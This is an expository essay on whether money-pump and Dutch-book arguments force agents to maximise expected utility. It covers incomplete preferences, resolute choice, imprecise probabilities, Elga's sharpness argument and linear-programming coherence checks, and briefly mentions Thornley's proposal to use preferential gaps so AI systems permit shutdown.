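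In 2013 Gustafsson gave an argument that involves no exploiter. The candidate with circular preferences over three professorships chooses once, from all three, and whichever he picks, he prefers another. Levy objects that someone's preferences between pairs don't settle what he prefers among three. He borrows John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would look cowardly in that choice. Offered all three, Maurice may happily choose Rome, because choosing it over the mountains seems cultured. Levy therefore thinks the version without an exploiter also fails.

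### Waste without an adversary

Another way to argue for coherence without an adversary is to show that an inconsistent agent wastes its own resources. Arbital gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he succeeds, he will spend as if he had put a single price on a life. If no single price fits his decisions, he could have saved more people by spending the same money differently.

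Suppose a hospital lets each ward set its own limit on spending per life saved. The cardiac ward sets its limit at $900,000, and the neonatal ward sets its at $300,000. This year the cardiac ward buys four treatments at $900,000 each, and the neonatal ward turns down eight at $450,000 each. Each treatment would save one life, so the hospital could have saved eight people instead of four with the same $3.6 million.

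If the hospital moves *M* dollars from treatments that cost *p* per life to treatments that cost a smaller amount *q*, it saves *M*/*q* − *M*/*p* more lives. If it leaves the money where it is, it loses those lives, even though nobody has tricked it and nobody else gains them. The definition of relative unexploitability doesn't count this loss, because it measures only what an adversary can win.

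The hospital might answer that it cares more about heart patients, which could justify paying more for them. But preferences can't justify every pattern of trades. In Arbital's example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. As long as she wants apples at all, she is worse off however she ranks the two fruits.

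How much the hospital wastes depends on which treatments come up. With the same two limits, if the neonatal ward had turned down just two treatments at $450,000, the hospital could have saved only one more life. If every treatment the ward turned down had cost more than $900,000 per life, the hospital would have wasted nothing, because it would then have bought the same treatments as a hospital with a single limit of $900,000. Arbital notes that the result can also fail when items are large. A $45 million unit that would save 100 lives costs $450,000 per life, but a hospital with only $3.6 million to move cannot buy it.

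Inconsistent credences can cause the same kind of waste. A farmer has credence 0.60 in rain and 0.60 in no rain. Covering her hay will save $100 if it rains, and watering her vegetables will save $100 if it doesn't. Each job costs $55 in labour and has an expected saving of $60 by her credences, so she does both and spends $110 to save $100, whatever the weather.

But the farmer is sure to lose only if each job costs less than $60 and the two together cost more than $100. If each cost $45, a consistent farmer with credence 0.5 in rain would also do both, and if each cost $65, that farmer would also do neither. A bettor who knew her credences would set prices in the range where she loses, whereas the costs of farm work fall there only by chance. An agent that wants to avoid waste therefore has reason to fix the inconsistencies that repeatedly cause losses in its ordinary work, even if no adversary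 could find them, but little reason to fix the rest.

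## Can an agent avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility?

An inconsistent agent may be safe because every adversary it meets is too ignorant or too poor to exploit it. It would lose that protection against an adversary who knows all its preferences and has unlimited computing power, money and access. But in *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley found that none of the theorems people cite proves that any agent that does not maximise expected utility will pursue some dominated strategy, though many writers on AI safety have assumed that they do.

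### What the theorems assume

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the four axioms to maximising expected utility without reference to losses, so it cannot show that an agent that breaks an axiom will suffer a loss. Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, has the same limitation. The Dutch Book theorem does concern losses, but it constrains only credences, so an agent with perfect credences could still have circular preferences over cities.

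The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation. It concerns policies, each of which fixes an action for every observation the agent might make. A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the various circumstances. A plane separates the agent's policy from every point that would dominate it, and the probabilities are derived from that plane. The proof assumes complete and transitive preferences, because each outcome's utility must be a single number.

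One critic replied that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small theorem about money pumps. If an agent puts a price on every switch between two states of the world, and no round trip loses it money overall, then its preferences contain no three-step cycle. Thornley accepted the proof. But an agent without cycles may still be far from maximising expected utility, and an agent that can price every switch already has complete preferences.

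### An egg, an album and a dollar

An agent that must choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences, because it can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, and will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, even if a dollar is added to the egg. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

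Suppose an agent with this gap owns the egg. A dealer offers the album in exchange for the egg, and announces that he will then sell the egg back for the album and a dollar. Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus but doesn't rank B against either. It has no preference against either swap, but if it makes both, it will have paid a dollar for an egg it could have kept.

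The agent does not have to make both trades. If it tossed a fair coin at each offer, it would accept both and lose the dollar one time in four. It would be equally likely to stop at the album, leaving the dealer with an egg he may not have wanted. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls such pumps "non-forcing" and considers them implausible as exploitation schemes.

Thornley's agent removes even the one-in-four chance by following a policy of never choosing an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. It turned down A when it gave up the egg, so it refuses A-minus and keeps the album. Refusing violates no strict preference, because the agent never preferred A-minus to the album.

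The policy never conflicts with an agent's strict preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows the offers in advance, and it reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now take Y or Z. It likes Y less than X, so the policy leaves only Z. Taking Z goes against a strict preference only if the agent likes Z less than Y. By transitivity, it would then also like Z less than X. Both remaining options would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

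If the agent lacks foresight, the policy can rule out all its options. Suppose it takes the album, rain unexpectedly ruins it, and the dealer then offers the egg back for the ruined album and a dollar. Keeping the ruined album and paying to get the egg back are both worse than the egg it gave up, so the policy allows neither. A sensible version would let the agent take the better of the two, and the loss would be due to the rain.

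### A pump for cautious agents

Gustafsson has another pump for completeness, in which the agent has to pay. The agent owns the egg and knows that the dealer will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album with a page torn out.

Suppose the agent would still have no preference between the egg and the album if keeping the egg meant losing two dollars or if the album had a torn page. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent will not give up a safe option and risk getting something worse when nothing it might get is better. If it refused the third offer, it might accept the fourth and get the torn album, which is worse than the intact one. Otherwise it would keep the egg, which it doesn't prefer to the intact album. It would therefore accept the third offer. So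 if it refused the first offer, it would be choosing between paying $2 and having the album, and it might do either. Paying $2 is worse than paying $1, and the agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar, so it pays the first dollar.

Thornley's policy also prevents this money pump. The agent would never take the torn album after turning down the intact one, or pay $2 after refusing to pay $1. It can safely refuse the first offer because it will end up with either the egg or the intact album.

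Gustafsson rejects the policy because he holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent holds the album, the egg it could have kept is no longer relevant to its choice. In a forum reply to Thornley, Gustafsson argued that the agent then has no reason to rule out A-minus, since nothing still available is better. He accepts in the book that his pump would fail if rationality required agents to follow their plans whenever they did not prefer to depart from them, but he denies that rationality requires this.

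Even if he is right, his argument matters more for a theory of rationality than for predicting how agents will behave. It shows at most that an agent could abandon the policy without being irrational. It gives no reason to think the agent will do so, and an agent that keeps the policy loses nothing. Developers could build the policy in, though the agent would then need enough memory to track the options it had turned down.

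### When sticking to a plan hurts

An agent with circular preferences cannot avoid exploitation so easily. In Gustafsson's version of the taxi case, the driver first offers to go away for 50 dollars. The passenger can stay in Berkeley for nothing only by refusing all three of the driver's offers. But the last offer is a free ride to San Francisco, which the passenger strictly prefers to staying, and by then it has nothing further to gain by refusing.

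Following a plan that one would not follow if one hadn't adopted it earlier is resolute choice, the standard reply to money pumps. Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of it and rejects them all:

- The agent could simply act against its preference, which he thinks irrational, since that preference already takes into account everything the agent cares about.
- It could change its preferences when it adopts the plan, but if it has to abandon its original preferences to be safe, the argument against them has succeeded.
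- It could make itself unable to deviate, but that is a further option which the original problem did not include, and it may have a cost of its own.
- It could have a second-order preference for being steadfast, but this should already be part of its overall preferences.
- It could care about whether it has kept to the plan. Gustafsson replies that a past decision is no reason to stick to a plan once the reasons for making it have gone.
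- It could follow the plan only where it doesn't prefer to deviate. This protects an agent with gaps, as Thornley's policy does, but not the taxi passenger.

An engineer might not care whether following a stored plan is irrational, since a program can do it either way. But if a preference is just a disposition to choose, a program that reliably stays in Berkeley when offered San Francisco does not prefer San Francisco on that occasion. It is then unclear in what sense its preferences are still circular.

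### A theorem from two money pumps

One commenter on Thornley's essay tried to supply the missing theorem by adding two money pumps to the complete class theorem. An agent that violates transitivity will pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. An agent that cannot compare two goods will accept a swap in either direction, so an exploiter can choose the direction that completes the pump. If these pumps force preferences to be transitive and complete, the complete class theorem then implies that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation.

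Thornley answered that the money pump for completeness doesn't work against an agent following his policy, and that the other money pump rules out only cycles. Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one. If he cares only about taste, he is indifferent in the first two comparisons, so he has no cycle of strict preferences.

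Another commenter found a case where Thornley's policy does force an agent to choose against a strict preference. The agent strictly prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it picks C. Without the policy, it would then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up with A less two pennies. The policy keeps it at C, even though it strictly prefers B to C, because it has already turned down A and likes B less than A. This can happen because the agent's strict preferences are not transitive.

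An agent with foresight still avoids the loss. It can see that picking C will lead to A minus two pennies, so it picks A. But Thornley conceded that an AI system might not know what trades are coming, in which case there may be some reason to expect its preferences to be transitive.

### Committees and contracts

In *Why Subagents?*, written some years before Thornley's essay, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth modelled an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee makes a trade only if everyone agrees. He argued that nobody could exploit such a committee, although no single utility function described it. Four years later he withdrew this claim in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, and argued that gaps do lead to a dominated strategy.

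In one example, John and David share a pizza and receive three random offers to replace it. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

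They can do better by signing a contract before the offers arrive. With some probability John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and with some probability David gives up his veto on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They set the probabilities so that anchovy turns up as often as before. Suppose that 100 evenings without a contract would end with 30 mushroom pizzas, 30 anchovy and 40 pepperoni. If the contract turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy into pepperoni, the totals become 20, 30 and 50, which both men prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them. They acknowledge that their committee members look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading, and that the bargain may fail if members expect different offers.

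In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that it considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. A committee that trades only for what it strictly prefers will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, even if it could then swap anchovy for pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. An agent that has the same gaps in its preferences but looks ahead will accept anchovy in the hope of getting pepperoni. If it never gets pepperoni, it still has anchovy, which it doesn't rank below mushroom.

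The vetoing committee also loses nothing to an adversary, since it only misses an improvement. Similarly, one speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* says that a market has a weak form of efficiency if nobody can pump money out of it, but he thinks markets lack the stronger form that some people infer from this.

### Does the agent end up with complete preferences anyway?

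In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen aims to prove that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid missed gains as well as losses. His agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and drops any that was strictly worse than another at an earlier point. If it knows what choices lie ahead, it never ends up following a plan that is strictly worse than another available one, even when outcomes depend on chance. Petersen needs to assume only strong acyclicity, not transitivity. Strong acyclicity rules out any loop of preferences and indifferences that contains at least one strict preference.

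The result matters to Thornley because he has proposed using preferential gaps to build AI systems that allow people to shut them down. If a history of choices gradually filled in the gaps, that protection might disappear. One commenter argued that this would happen because, after enough offers, the agent's memory of what it had turned down would determine its choices, and it would look from outside as if it had complete preferences.

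Thornley answered that he was still working out his view of such worries. Another commenter objected that an observer learns less than this. If the agent gives up the egg and then refuses to buy it back, the observer learns that it doesn't strictly prefer the egg to the album, but not what it would have done if offered a choice between the album and the egg less a dollar. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. He also proves that when agents do not know what choices lie ahead, the gaps in their preferences do not fill in at all unless new options appear, and even then some gaps always remain.

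A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that the proposal just moves all the filling-in of preferences to the first moment, when the agent picks its plan. The critic has a point, since an observer who sees only one run can always find a complete ranking that fits what the agent did. But the difference between indifference and a gap in preferences would show up over many runs. Suppose a hundred copies of the agent choose between the egg and the album, and a hundred more choose after someone adds a dollar to the egg. If the copies were indifferent, all of the second hundred would choose the egg. If they have a gap, both groups may split. An agent that picked a utility function at random for each problem would split in the same way, and no single utility function would describe its choices across problems. The critic would be right only about an agent that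 picked one utility function at the start and kept it.

### Why continuity has no pump

Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for the second bar. These preferences violate continuity. Suppose an adversary controls a risk to this person's life and offers to remove it for a penny. The person will pay whether the risk is 10 per cent, one in a thousand or one in a billion, so the adversary never has to lower his price as the risk shrinks.

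This is quasi-exploitation, because the adversary gets a fixed payment for almost nothing, but the person doesn't suffer a sure loss. One time in a billion, paying the penny saves their life. To condemn the preference, Gustafsson needs a further principle against paying a fixed price for a change whose probability can be arbitrarily small. He admits that this principle may be less plausible than his principle against plain exploitation. He adds that someone who valued life infinitely more than money would pay any finite sum for the tiniest reduction in risk, which he considers fanatical.

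An AI system could have preferences like these, for instance if it gave infinite weight to preventing some catastrophe. An adversary would still find it hard to profit from them. Before paying an adversary 100 dollars to reduce the risk, the system would consider whether the adversary was lying and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s how to describe agents that violate continuity, by replacing the single utility number with an ordered list. Options are compared by their first entries, and by their second only if the first are equal.

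### What an unlimited adversary can enforce

Some of Gustafsson's money pumps work without assuming completeness. One exploits an agent whose preferences form a loop with at least one strict preference, even if the other steps are indifferences, given a further assumption about how the agent ranks slightly worse options or gambles. Another exploits an agent that prefers A to B but prefers a gamble between B and C to the same gamble with A in place of B. An agent that never chooses against a strict preference cannot escape these pumps by remembering what it turned down. An unlimited adversary can therefore exploit violations of strong acyclicity and of a weak form of independence.

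But the adversary cannot enforce continuity, nor can it enforce completeness against an agent that follows Thornley's policy. The failure to enforce completeness also weakens the case for the rest of expected utility theory, because Gustafsson assumes completeness in his money pumps for full transitivity and for the stronger form of independence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. So even safety from every possible adversary does not require an agent to have a single utility function. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and shows that a set of expected-utility functions can then represent the agent's preferences. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher.

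Rationality still constrains an agent whose preferences have gaps. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But both boxes offer the same chance of each prize, and the left box also contains a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must prefer the left box.

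Petersen also cites Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, who showed that preferences satisfy strong acyclicity exactly when some complete and transitive ranking agrees with all of them. An observer can therefore find such a ranking for any agent that survives the pumps that exploit loops. If the agent has gaps in its preferences, several rankings will fit, and they will differ on whether the egg or the album ranks higher.

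## How much less than full coherence does avoiding sure loss demand?

An agent's credences can have gaps, just as its preferences between an egg and an album can. The betting arguments rule this out because they use one price for both buying and selling a bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, de Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. C.A.B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, P.M. Williams considered weakening it in 1975, and Peter Walley built a full theory of statistical inference on their ideas in 1991. In this theory, known as imprecise probability, an agent has separate buying and selling prices for each bet and may decline to trade at any price between them.

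### Two prices instead of one

De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, use coin tosses to explain why an agent might want separate buying and selling prices. Suppose an agent knows that one coin is symmetrical and knows nothing about another, which could be loaded or have two heads. If it must buy and sell at a single price, it has to treat both coins alike, because 50 cents is the only price for a ticket paying a dollar on heads that favours neither side. With two prices, it can be indifferent about betting on the symmetrical coin and trade those tickets at 50 cents, while remaining undecided about the unknown coin and refusing to pay anything for a ticket or to sell one for less than a dollar.

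A gamble is any payoff that depends on an uncertain outcome. The agent's lower prevision for a gamble *f*, *L*(*f*), is the highest price at which it commits to buy *f*. Its upper prevision, *U*(*f*), is the lowest price at which it commits to sell *f*. Selling a gamble amounts to buying its negative, so *U*(*f*) = −*L*(−*f*). For one-dollar tickets, the selling price for rain is therefore a dollar minus the buying price for no rain.

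Suppose the agent will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket on rain or a ticket on no rain, but will not sell either for less than 60 cents. A bookmaker can no longer profit by buying both. But if the agent will pay 60 cents for each ticket, a bookmaker can still sell it both for $1.20, and the agent is certain to get only $1 back.

A set of probability functions can represent such an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of the set as a committee whose members each have their own probability function. If the members' probabilities of rain run from 0.40 to 0.60, the agent pays at most 40 cents for a ticket on rain, the highest price that every member would pay.

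### Safe prices and coherent prices

Prices avoid sure loss if no package of purchases at those prices loses money in every outcome. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, state this for gambles *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ and any stakes *λ*ᵢ ≥ 0:

max over outcomes *ω* of Σ *λ*ᵢ [*f*ᵢ(*ω*) − *L*(*f*ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

The bracket is what the agent gains when it buys one unit of a gamble at its own price. The condition holds exactly when some probability function gives every gamble an expected value at least as high as its price. Under such a function, no purchase has a negative expected gain, so no package of purchases does either. A package that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such package exists.

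Walley's condition of coherence asks for more. For every gamble *f*₀ that the agent has priced, and every stake *λ*₀ ≥ 0, it requires that

max over outcomes *ω* of Σ *λ*ᵢ [*f*ᵢ(*ω*) − *L*(*f*ᵢ)] − *λ*₀ [*f*₀(*ω*) − *L*(*f*₀)] ≥ 0.

According to Pelessoni and Vicig's *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, avoiding sure loss considers only bets in favour of the gambles, whereas coherence also allows one bet against a gamble, *f*₀. If the combined gain from these bets is negative in every outcome, the stated price for *f*₀ is too low, because the agent could pay slightly more and still do better in every outcome than with a package of bets it already accepts. Prices are coherent when each one is the lowest expected value under the probability functions compatible with them.

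Coherence in Walley's sense is still weaker than full coherence, which requires a single probability function and so a single price for each gamble. When buying and selling prices are equal, as they are in the classical Dutch book argument, any prices that avoid sure loss are also coherent. That argument therefore cannot be used to distinguish avoiding sure loss from coherence.

### A good bet declined

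Ann, Bob and Carol are running for mayor, and exactly one of them will win. An agent will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Ann wins, and up to 30 cents for a similar ticket on Bob. But it will pay at most 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if either Ann or Bob wins.

Nobody can force a loss on this agent by selling it tickets at these prices. A probability function that gives Ann 0.30, Bob 0.30 and Carol 0.40 values the three tickets at 30, 30 and 60 cents, and the agent pays no more than that for any of them. For example, someone who sells the agent all three tickets collects $1.10 but has to pay out $2 if Ann or Bob wins.

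The prices are not coherent, though. Any function that respects both 30-cent prices gives Ann or Bob a probability of at least 0.60, so 50 cents is too low for the combined ticket. Walley's method for correcting such a price is called natural extension. The corrected price *E*(*f*) is the highest *α* for which some stakes *λ*ᵢ ≥ 0 satisfy

*f*(*ω*) − *α* ≥ Σ *λ*ᵢ [*f*ᵢ(*ω*) − *L*(*f*ᵢ)] in every outcome *ω*.

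In other words, buying *f* for *α* must do at least as well, whatever happens, as some package that the agent already accepts. One ticket on Ann and one on Bob together cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if either wins, just like a combined ticket bought for 60 cents, so 60 cents qualifies as *α*. No higher price does, because the function above assigns the combined ticket a value of only 60 cents and assigns every accepted package a value no less than its cost. The correction also lowers the agent's price for selling a ticket on Carol from 50 cents to 40.

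Now suppose a seller offers the combined ticket for 55 cents. The agent refuses, although it would pay a total of 60 cents for two tickets that together give the same payoff. It loses no money by refusing, but it gives up an expected gain of at least 5 cents under every probability function compatible with its own prices.

If the single tickets are on sale at 30 cents each, the agent will buy those and pay 60 cents for what it could have bought for 55. This is a dominated strategy, and a middleman could profit from it. He buys the combined ticket for 55 cents, sells the agent the two single tickets for 60, and keeps 5 cents whoever wins. The agent still hasn't suffered a sure loss, since it gains 40 cents if Ann or Bob wins. The middleman hasn't made a sure profit from the agent alone either, because he needs another seller who will accept 55 cents.

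De Cooman and Miranda compare natural extension to working out what follows logically from a set of premises. An agent that avoids sure loss is like someone whose premises don't contradict each other, and a coherent agent is like someone who also accepts everything that follows from them. The comparison also fits an agent that fails to avoid sure loss, because contradictory premises imply everything. By raising the stakes, a bettor can lead such an agent to accept a sure loss of any size. Any purchase at any price is then better than some package the agent already accepts, so natural extension gives everything an infinite price. Pelessoni and Vicig note that natural extension gives finite prices only if the original prices avoid sure loss.

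### Caution is always safe

A buying price can expose an agent to a sure loss only by being too high. If a probability function gives every ticket an expected value at least as high as its buying price, it still does when the prices fall, so an agent that avoids sure loss can cut its prices as far as it likes. Pelessoni and Vicig consider avoiding sure loss too weak a condition in many respects. It allows two kinds of pricing that coherence forbids. An agent can offer only 20 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar, and it can offer 30 cents for a ticket on Ann but 10 cents for a ticket on Ann or Bob, even though the second ticket pays whenever the first does.

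An exploitable agent can therefore become safe without making its opinions coherent. Pelessoni and Vicig show how to calculate the smallest amount that an agent can cut from every price to remove a sure loss. For the agent that pays 60 cents for rain and 60 cents for no rain, this is 10 cents. Such a cut always exists if the list of prices is finite, and an agent that can't calculate the smallest one can make a bigger one. The threat of exploitation gives an agent a reason to bid less, but bidding less doesn't bring it any closer to having a single probability function.

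Even coherent prices can be extremely cautious. An agent that never pays more for a gamble than the least it could return has coherent prices and can never lose money, but it refuses every bet it could lose. It may also be unable to learn. Suppose one of two hypotheses must be true, and the agent's probability for each ranges from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the standard way of updating leaves this range unchanged after any evidence possible under both hypotheses. Probabilities of 0 and 1 stay the same, and the updated values of the others still cover everything in between. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, but pointed out that an agent with a slightly narrower starting range can reach reasonable conclusions.

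### Checking the prices by linear programming

When the possible outcomes can be listed, a computer can check both conditions by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. To test for sure loss, the program searches for stakes that make the agent's best result as bad as possible. If that result can't go below zero, the prices avoid sure loss. If it can, the agent can be made to lose whatever happens, and raising the stakes increases the loss without limit.

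The program can also look directly for a probability function that respects the prices. In the mayoral case, it needs three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, none of them negative, such that

*a* ≥ 0.30, *b* ≥ 0.30, *a* + *b* ≥ 0.50 and *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

The numbers 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 satisfy all of these constraints, so the agent avoids sure loss. Checking coherence also requires finding, for each price, the lowest expected value that the constraints allow. The lowest values of *a* and *b* are both 0.30, which match the prices of the single tickets. The lowest value of *a* + *b* is 0.60, which is higher than the agent's price of 50 cents.

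Nakharutai and colleagues compared three algorithms for the sure-loss test on randomly generated sets of bets. They found no noticeable difference in speed on small problems, but on large ones their improved version of one method ran at least three times faster than the others. The main obstacle is the number of outcomes. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers, and the test becomes computationally hard when the outcomes are described by logical formulas rather than listed.

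### Is it irrational to turn down a sure gain?

The agent that refuses the combined ticket at 55 cents makes a mistake by its own standards. De Cooman and Miranda hold that anyone who accepts a gamble should accept any other that pays at least as much in every outcome, and the refused purchase is 5 cents better than one the agent would make. On the diagnostic reading of Dutch book arguments, the agent has the same fault as Skyrms's bookmaker, because it puts two prices on the same payoff. It is less clear whether an agent with coherent prices can also be at fault for what it turns down.

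Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that it can. Suppose an agent's probability of rain tomorrow ranges from 0.10 to 0.80. It is offered a "dry bet", which wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and immediately afterwards a "rain bet", which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. The agent cares only about money, knows about both offers in advance, and will learn nothing in between. If it accepts both bets, it is certain to gain $5.

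An agent with a single probability *x* of rain expects to gain 15 − 25*x* dollars from the dry bet and 25*x* − 10 from the rain bet. It will accept the dry bet if *x* is below 0.60 and the rain bet if *x* is above 0.40, so it always accepts at least one. For the agent with a range of probabilities, the expected gain runs from −$5 to $12.50 on the dry bet and from −$7.50 to $10 on the rain bet. If it judges each bet separately and accepts only when the expected gain is positive under all its probability functions, it will accept neither. It would accept the two bets as a package, since coherence requires it to accept a sure gain.

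Elga considers it plainly irrational to refuse both bets. He argues that no acceptable rule for choosing with a range of probabilities both forbids this and leaves the agent some freedom:

- Permissive rules, including Walley's, treat each bet as optional, so they allow the agent to refuse both.
- A midpoint rule tells the agent to bet as if the probability were 0.45. But if the evidence is too vague to justify an exact probability, it is odd that it should justify exact betting odds.
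- A narrowing rule says that refusing the dry bet shrinks the range to between 0.60 and 0.80, so that the agent then accepts the rain bet. This changes the agent's opinion without any evidence. By the same rule, someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain.
- A planning rule says that an agent that refuses the dry bet must plan to accept the rain bet, and a similar rule condemns the sequence of two refusals without condemning either one. Elga replies that if the agent cares only about money, the rain bet offers it the same choice whether or not it has already refused the dry bet.

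Gustafsson made a similar objection to Thornley's policy, and again an agent that sticks to its plan gets the better result. Petersen's agent, which never follows a plan that is strictly worse than another available one, would not refuse both bets.

Elga's argument does not work against the rule that an agent should choose whatever has the highest minimum expected utility. Sahlin and Weirich defend this rule against him in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Mahtani gives the calculation in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016). If the agent has accepted the dry bet, accepting the rain bet as well guarantees $5, whereas refusing it leaves a minimum of −$5, so it will accept. If it has refused the dry bet, accepting the rain bet has a minimum of −$7.50 and refusing has a minimum of zero, so it will refuse. An agent that foresees this knows that accepting the dry bet will lead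 to $5 and refusing it will lead to nothing, so it accepts both bets. Elga concedes the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but notes that the same rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

Mahtani raises a different objection, that people with imprecise credences cannot foresee their own choices. Someone with only a vague opinion about whether it will rain in London on a day several years away might buy a ticket at 45 cents on a whim, then refuse the same ticket five minutes later. If so, they can't predict how they will respond to the rain bet. This is a fair point about people, but an agent that calculates the minimum every time would know what it was going to do. Mahtani also allows that the planning and sequence rules might survive her objection.

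Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and they defend rules that merely permit an agent to refuse both bets. They add that if his argument worked, a parallel argument would show that no two goods are ever incomparable. Elga's case shows that an agent with imprecise credences can miss a sure gain if it judges each bet in isolation. But foresight or a plan can prevent this mistake, so the case doesn't show that the agent needs a single probability.

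### What unexploitability leaves open

An exploiter wouldn't offer the agent both of Elga's bets, because he would be certain to lose $5 if it accepted them. But two bookmakers who disagreed about the weather might each offer one. A bookmaker who thinks the chance of rain is above 60 per cent expects to profit by offering the dry bet, and one who thinks it is below 40 per cent expects to profit by offering the rain bet. An agent that accepts both offers is $5 richer than one that refuses both. So competition may push an agent to stop missing sure gains even if exploiters don't. The agent could do this by looking ahead, while its probability of rain still ranged from 0.10 to 0.80.

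If all we know is that an agent is unexploitable, we can't safely forecast its choices by treating it as an expected-utility maximiser. For any agent that avoids sure loss, some probability function makes every purchase at its stated prices look reasonable. In the mayoral case, one such function gives Ann 0.30, Bob 0.30 and Carol 0.40. Someone who relied on it would expect the agent to buy the combined ticket at 55 cents, but the agent would refuse. No probability function fits all of the agent's choices, because refusing the combined ticket makes sense only if the probability that Ann or Bob wins is at most 0.55, while buying the single tickets at 30 cents each makes sense only if it is at least 0.60.

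## Can any real reasoner be fully coherent?

The linear program for the mayoral election had three unknowns, one for each candidate who might win. For an agent with opinions about 50 yes-or-no questions, the program needs an unknown for every combination of answers, which makes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that went through a billion combinations a second would take 13 days, and with 100 questions it would take about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods can often skip most of the combinations, so we can't tell from these numbers alone whether an agent can be fully coherent. It also matters whether an exploiter faces the same difficulty.

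### Does any probability function fit?

In 1986 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson asked whether an agent with credence 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B can have credence 0.6 in "if A then B", which in standard logic is false only when A is true and B is false. It can't. The probability that A is true and B is false must be at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the agent's credence in "if A then B" can be at most 0.5. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, studied the general problem. An agent gives credences *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ to *m* formulas built from *n* propositions. A world is a complete list of which propositions are true and which are false. The credences are coherent if one can give every world *w* a weight *π*(*w*) ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to 1, so that for each formula *i*

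Σ *π*(*w*) over the worlds where formula *i* is true = *p*ᵢ.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A full set of weights would prove that credences are coherent, but with 50 propositions nobody could write it out. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that for credences in *m* formulas, *m* + 1 worlds are always enough. The weights have to satisfy *m* + 1 equations, one for each formula and one for the total. If more than *m* + 1 worlds have positive weight, there are more unknowns than equations, so one can shift weight among those worlds, still satisfying every equation, until some world's weight reaches zero. One then drops that world and repeats the process until at most *m* + 1 remain. An agent with 200 credences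 about 50 propositions can therefore prove its coherence with at most 201 worlds.

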